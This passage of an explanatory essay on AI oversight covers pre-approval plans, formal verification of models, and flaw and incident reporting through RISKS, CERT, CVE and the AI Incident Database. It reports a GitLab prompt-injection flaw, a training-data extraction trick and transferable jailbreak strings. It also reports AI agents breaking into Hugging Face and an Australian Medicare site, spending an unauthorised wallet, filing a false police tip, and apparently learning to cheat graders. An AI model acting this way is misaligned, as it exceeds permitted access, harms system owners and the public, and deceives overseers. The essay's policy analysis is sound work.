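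The plan specifies which changes to the model are acceptable, rather than how the model must behave. The improvement from 445 to 455 could mean that the new version catches 25 patients whom the old one missed and misses 15 whom the old one caught. A plan could limit such reversals, but one that sets only an average would allow them. The maker also needs new test images from time to time, because after several years of choosing versions that pass on the same 500 patients, it will have tuned the software to them.

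These problems are manageable because specialists can examine a patient and mostly agree on whether the eye is diseased. Developers of general-purpose models have no comparable set of agreed answers, so advance approval probably won't transfer to chatbots unless their purposes are defined much more narrowly.

### Whether anyone can prove a learned model safe

Some guarantees about learned models are already easy to prove. The loan model's score is a weighted sum, and the weight on income is positive, so a higher income, with everything else equal, can never turn any applicant's approval into a refusal. An analyst can prove this by reading that one weight. Large networks are harder. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of small neural networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, designed to help drones avoid collisions.

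David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers combine a mathematical model of the world, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves a system satisfies that statement or bounds the chance that it won't. Another approach checks a learned model's output instead of the model itself. The model writes an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and a small, trusted checker accepts or rejects the proof.

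That revives the method behind class A1 and extends the proof to the code. Researchers had already done this by hand in 2009 for seL4, a small operating-system core, with about 20 person-years of work. AI systems can now write many such proofs, so labour is becoming a much smaller obstacle.

Sceptics reply that labour was never the main obstacle for learned models. A proof concerns a mathematical object, and nobody has a formula for "never help anyone build a weapon" or a model of human society accurate enough to predict harm. Any mistake in the statement of safety passes into the guarantee, much as the requirements errors that Leveson and Turner described pass into code. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that formal verification of aircraft computers is tractable only if engineers design the system for it. But developers design large neural networks for capability and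 then look for ways to check them.

The optimists look right about programs that models write and the limits placed around models, where someone can state exactly what must hold. Nobody can yet specify the general conduct of a large model that precisely, so the sceptics look right about that, at least for now. A proof could establish, for example, that a sandbox lets an agent reach only the addresses on a list. That restriction would prevent a break-in like the one at Hugging Face only if the list was right and the specification covered every route out.

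## Reporting flaws and incidents

Some faults always get past pre-release certification, so software users have also relied on people who report them and organisations that pass the reports on. The computer ethics era left three lasting ways of doing this: the RISKS Digest, a public record of computer failures; the CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports of security flaws to the people who can fix them; and CVE, a catalogue that gives each flaw one number. Researchers and lawmakers have copied all three for AI. The copies record what happened well, but they often don't show what needs fixing. In 2026 they also depended on companies that took months to notice what their own models had done.

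### The digest, the hotline and the number

Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, started the RISKS Digest in August 1985 with ACM's backing. Readers emailed accounts of computer failures, Neumann chose and edited them, and other readers corrected them in later issues. Reporting was voluntary, and Neumann had no power to investigate. RISKS was therefore a good guide to the kinds of failure that happen but, like Donn Parker's newspaper cases, a poor guide to how often they happen.

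When the Morris worm spread in 1988, administrators had no obvious place to call. The Defense Department responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which ran a 24-hour hotline. The center helped sites under attack, told software makers about flaws and published warnings once a fix was ready. It counted six incidents in 1988 and 137,529 in 2003. It then stopped publishing the figure because automated attacks had made the count nearly meaningless.

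Critics complained that software makers had little reason to fix flaws quickly while CERT kept them secret. Some researchers published flaws immediately, which put pressure on the makers but also informed attackers. In 2000 CERT adopted a compromise. It tells the maker first, then normally publishes the flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days.

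By the late 1990s each security product had its own name for the same flaw, so customers couldn't tell whether two warnings described the same problem. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, solved this in 1999 by publishing CVE, a common list that began with 321 entries. Authorised organisations, many of them software makers, now assign the CVE numbers. The list grew by 48,171 entries in 2025 and is forecast to grow by 70,135 in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*.

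### One flaw from finder to public notice

A flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code, went through the whole reporting system. GCVE's *CWE 1427* reproduces the public record.

1. **Finder.** Someone discovered that an attacker could read a private discussion by using prompt injection, which is text that a language model mistakes for its operator's instructions. The finder reported it through HackerOne, a company that handles such reports.
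2. **Maker.** GitLab tracked the problem on a page that outsiders couldn't open. The flaw became CVE-2024-3303. The year in the number dates from when GitLab reserved it, at least six weeks before the public heard.
3. **Patch.** GitLab fixed the flaw in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. Every earlier version back to 16.0 had it.
4. **Public notice.** The record appeared on 13 February 2025. An administrator running version 17.7.3 could see that it was vulnerable and which version to install.

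The old practice handled this AI flaw without changes because GitLab's product had versions, GitLab could revise how it built the model's prompts, and customers could install the update.

### What researchers and lawmakers copied

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, takes submissions from the public, as RISKS does, and assigns identifying numbers, as CVE does. People submit published reports of harm or near-harm from AI systems, and editors group reports of the same event under one number. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, up from 149 for 2023. The increase may partly reflect more press coverage, since the database relies mostly on journalists' reports.

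Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who had proposed the legal safe harbour for testers a year earlier, adapted CERT's practice to general-purpose models in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They wanted testers to use a standard form to record the system, its version, what happened, which policy it broke and how often it happened. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose model might share the problem. Developers would also run disclosure programmes that accept reports of any harmful behaviour, not only security flaws. When OpenAI started paying for bug reports in 2023, it excluded problems with what its models said.

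The EU AI Act added a legal duty for companies that sell high-risk systems to report any "serious incident" to the national authority. The term covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach. They can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The duty depends on the Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which the EU has postponed, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

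The reporting deadline is easier to apply to some harms than to others. If a robot kills a worker, the death has a clear date. If the lender's model illegally refuses too many people from one ethnic group, the breach appears only as a pattern across thousands of decisions, and the lender can argue for a long time about when it became aware.

### Where the copy strains

In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that if they told ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it eventually began printing text memorised from its training data, including strangers' contact details. They reported the flaw to OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. The disclosure procedure was exemplary, but OpenAI could only block requests of that kind. The researchers pointed out that the memorised text remains in the model's weights, and someone may find another way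 to extract it.

GitLab's engineers could look for the code that assembled the prompt. A harmful tendency in a trained model has no such location, and it may not appear every time. Suppose a tester reports that a chatbot encourages self-harm in 1 of every 200 conversations of a certain kind. The developer tries 100 conversations to check. The chance of seeing nothing is

(1 − 1/200)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61,

so the developer will probably close a correct report as impossible to reproduce. By the 3/n rule for reliability testing, it needs about 600 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and as many again after retraining. This is why a useful form asks how many times the tester tried as well as what went wrong.

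Models from different companies can also share a flaw without sharing any code. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues computed strings of characters that made freely downloadable models answer dangerous requests, and many of the strings also worked on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. CERT could handle a flaw in shared code by contacting everyone who used it, but nobody had a list of the models these strings would affect, because the flaw presumably came from some similarity in how companies train them.

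### Which AI flaws get a number

The CVE Program took a while to decide what to do about AI. Minutes from December 2024 record a board member's warning that outside organisations might set the boundaries if the program didn't (CVE Program, 2024). A month later, the program's AI working group surveyed its members on which cases should get a CVE number, with "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook and concluded that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025).

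The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August 2026, forbid anyone to grant or refuse a CVE number solely because a product uses AI. An AI flaw must meet the same definition as any other flaw, roughly a weakness that someone can exploit to break a product's security. Two flaws get separate numbers if the maker can fix one without fixing the other. Several products that are vulnerable because of shared code get one number. The maker normally decides first, and others can dispute its decision.

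Suppose a company sells a chatbot to many lenders. The rules would probably give these results:

| What goes wrong | Number? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The software around the model opens another customer's file without checking permission | Yes | An ordinary security flaw |
| A customer's text tricks the model into revealing a private file | Probably | It breaks a security policy, as at GitLab |
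| Someone planted a hidden trigger in the weights before release | Possibly | The rules allow numbers for products that someone has made malicious |
| An odd phrase gets past the filter on harmful answers | Probably not | Getting past an inherently imperfect defence doesn't normally count |
| The chatbot gives women worse advice | No | No effect on security |
| The developer finds a flaw in a model it never released | Normally no | The product was never public |

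NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* similarly argues that memorisation, bias and susceptibility to hostile inputs are properties of machine learning in general, so assigning a CVE number to one model would only restate that they exist. It makes an exception for deliberately poisoned weights, which people can identify and avoid. NVIDIA releases models and would rather keep them out of the catalogue, but it is right that a CVE number is most useful when an administrator can use it to find what to replace.

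CVE began as a way for people to be sure they were discussing the same flaw, and its rules recommend assigning numbers whether or not a fix exists. A number for the repeated-word trick would have let other developers record whether their models had the same problem. The stronger reason for leaving out bias and most harmful answers is that CVE covers security, and its users wouldn't know what to do with other kinds of flaws. Those need another catalogue. A single catalogue is also fragile. SC Media reports that a near-lapse in CVE's US federal funding in April 2025 prompted others to start rival numbering systems.

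### What companies reported in 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI set up a public page listing incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI didn't learn of three of the four newest, all from June, until August or September. In one case, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers hadn't given it.

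The page resembles RISKS more than CVE, because its readers learn what happened but get no patch to install. It does give clues to causes. The automated grader in the hospital case marked some of the agent's answers correct, and graders shape what a model learns. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, argued that OpenAI's agents had probably learned to cheat in earlier training because graders sometimes rewarded it. Publishing these clues is useful because other developers can check their own graders. But OpenAI decides what goes on the page, and the entry doesn't name the government whose website the agent entered.

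Australia had to wait for its own notice. In June an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from one health agency, it tried a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server run its instructions and read some of the server's files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, in Australian time, from documents that the government released in November:

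| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach, after reviewing billions of runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the Medicare agency see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |

The prime minister's office heard four days after that. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and send a full account, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026).

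The second case involved no security flaw to patch. On 18 July Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had marked the tip as spam but called the delay unacceptable, the Associated Press reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

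### How late is late

OpenAI's agent had found an ordinary flaw in somebody else's website, which put the company in the same position as GitLab's finder. In established practice, the finder tells the owner promptly, and the owner then has 45 or 90 days to patch the flaw before the public hears about it. OpenAI waited 29 days to tell the owner anything, and a criminal could have found the same flaw in that time. Even if its staff needed a week to confirm the facts, they could have sent a two-line warning.

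Legal deadlines are shorter than either company's delay, but none of the main ones clearly applied.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Limit | Did it cover these cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A maker learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product | 24 hours for a first warning | No, the flaw was in Australia's website |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The company becomes aware of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days | No |
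| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | The developer becomes aware of a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Probably not, since the harm was outside the EU |
| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | The developer discovers a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Probably not, since nobody was hurt |

Australia's breach-reporting laws mainly require the breached organisation to report. They are based on the assumption that an intruder wants to stay hidden and would ignore such a duty. An AI company whose agent has broken in by accident is a new kind of intruder. It has a legal department and a reputation to protect, so a duty to report could plausibly work on it.

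### Should reporting be compulsory?

The best argument for mandatory reporting is that one company's report prompts others to check their own models. Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure, and might still not know about them if OpenAI had kept quiet. A company that reports voluntarily bears all the embarrassment while its competitors learn from the report, so companies will probably report too little unless they are required to. The owner of a hacked system also can't fix the vulnerability until someone points it out.

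Opponents can first object to the volume of reports. When the CVE Program (2026) held a forum in July on flaws that AI tools discover, participants described large numbers of duplicates, false alarms and invented findings, many of them sent to unpaid maintainers of free software. The programme has since given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVE numbers to the flaws they find, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If the law required a report for every unwanted action by an agent, regulators could face a similar volume and have trouble finding the serious cases.

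Requiring people to report can also make them less candid. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system where American pilots report their own mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations by pilots who use it. The system receives more than 100,000 reports a year. Pilots might say much less if every report could become evidence against them. AI developers might too, particularly if Congress makes hacking by AI agents a crime.

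A third objection is that deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of a breach. If OpenAI had met a five-day limit counted from 12 August, Australia would have heard on 17 August, 59 days after the breach instead of 83. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI hadn't looked. It might even make companies slower to look, as a recklessness standard can.

These objections are good reasons to design the duty carefully, but not to do without one. If a developer's agent enters a system without permission, the developer could be required to send the system's owner a brief private warning within a few days, whether or not the agent did harm. Such warnings should be rare, and governments need to know if they are common. Public reports could come later, with some protection for companies that volunteer details. To address the problem of awareness, a separate rule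 should require developers to keep logs of what their agents do online and search them regularly. OpenAI says it now monitors all of its training and evaluation traffic for misaligned behaviour, so this seems manageable, at least for large developers. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, which could be an early chance to write such a duty into law.
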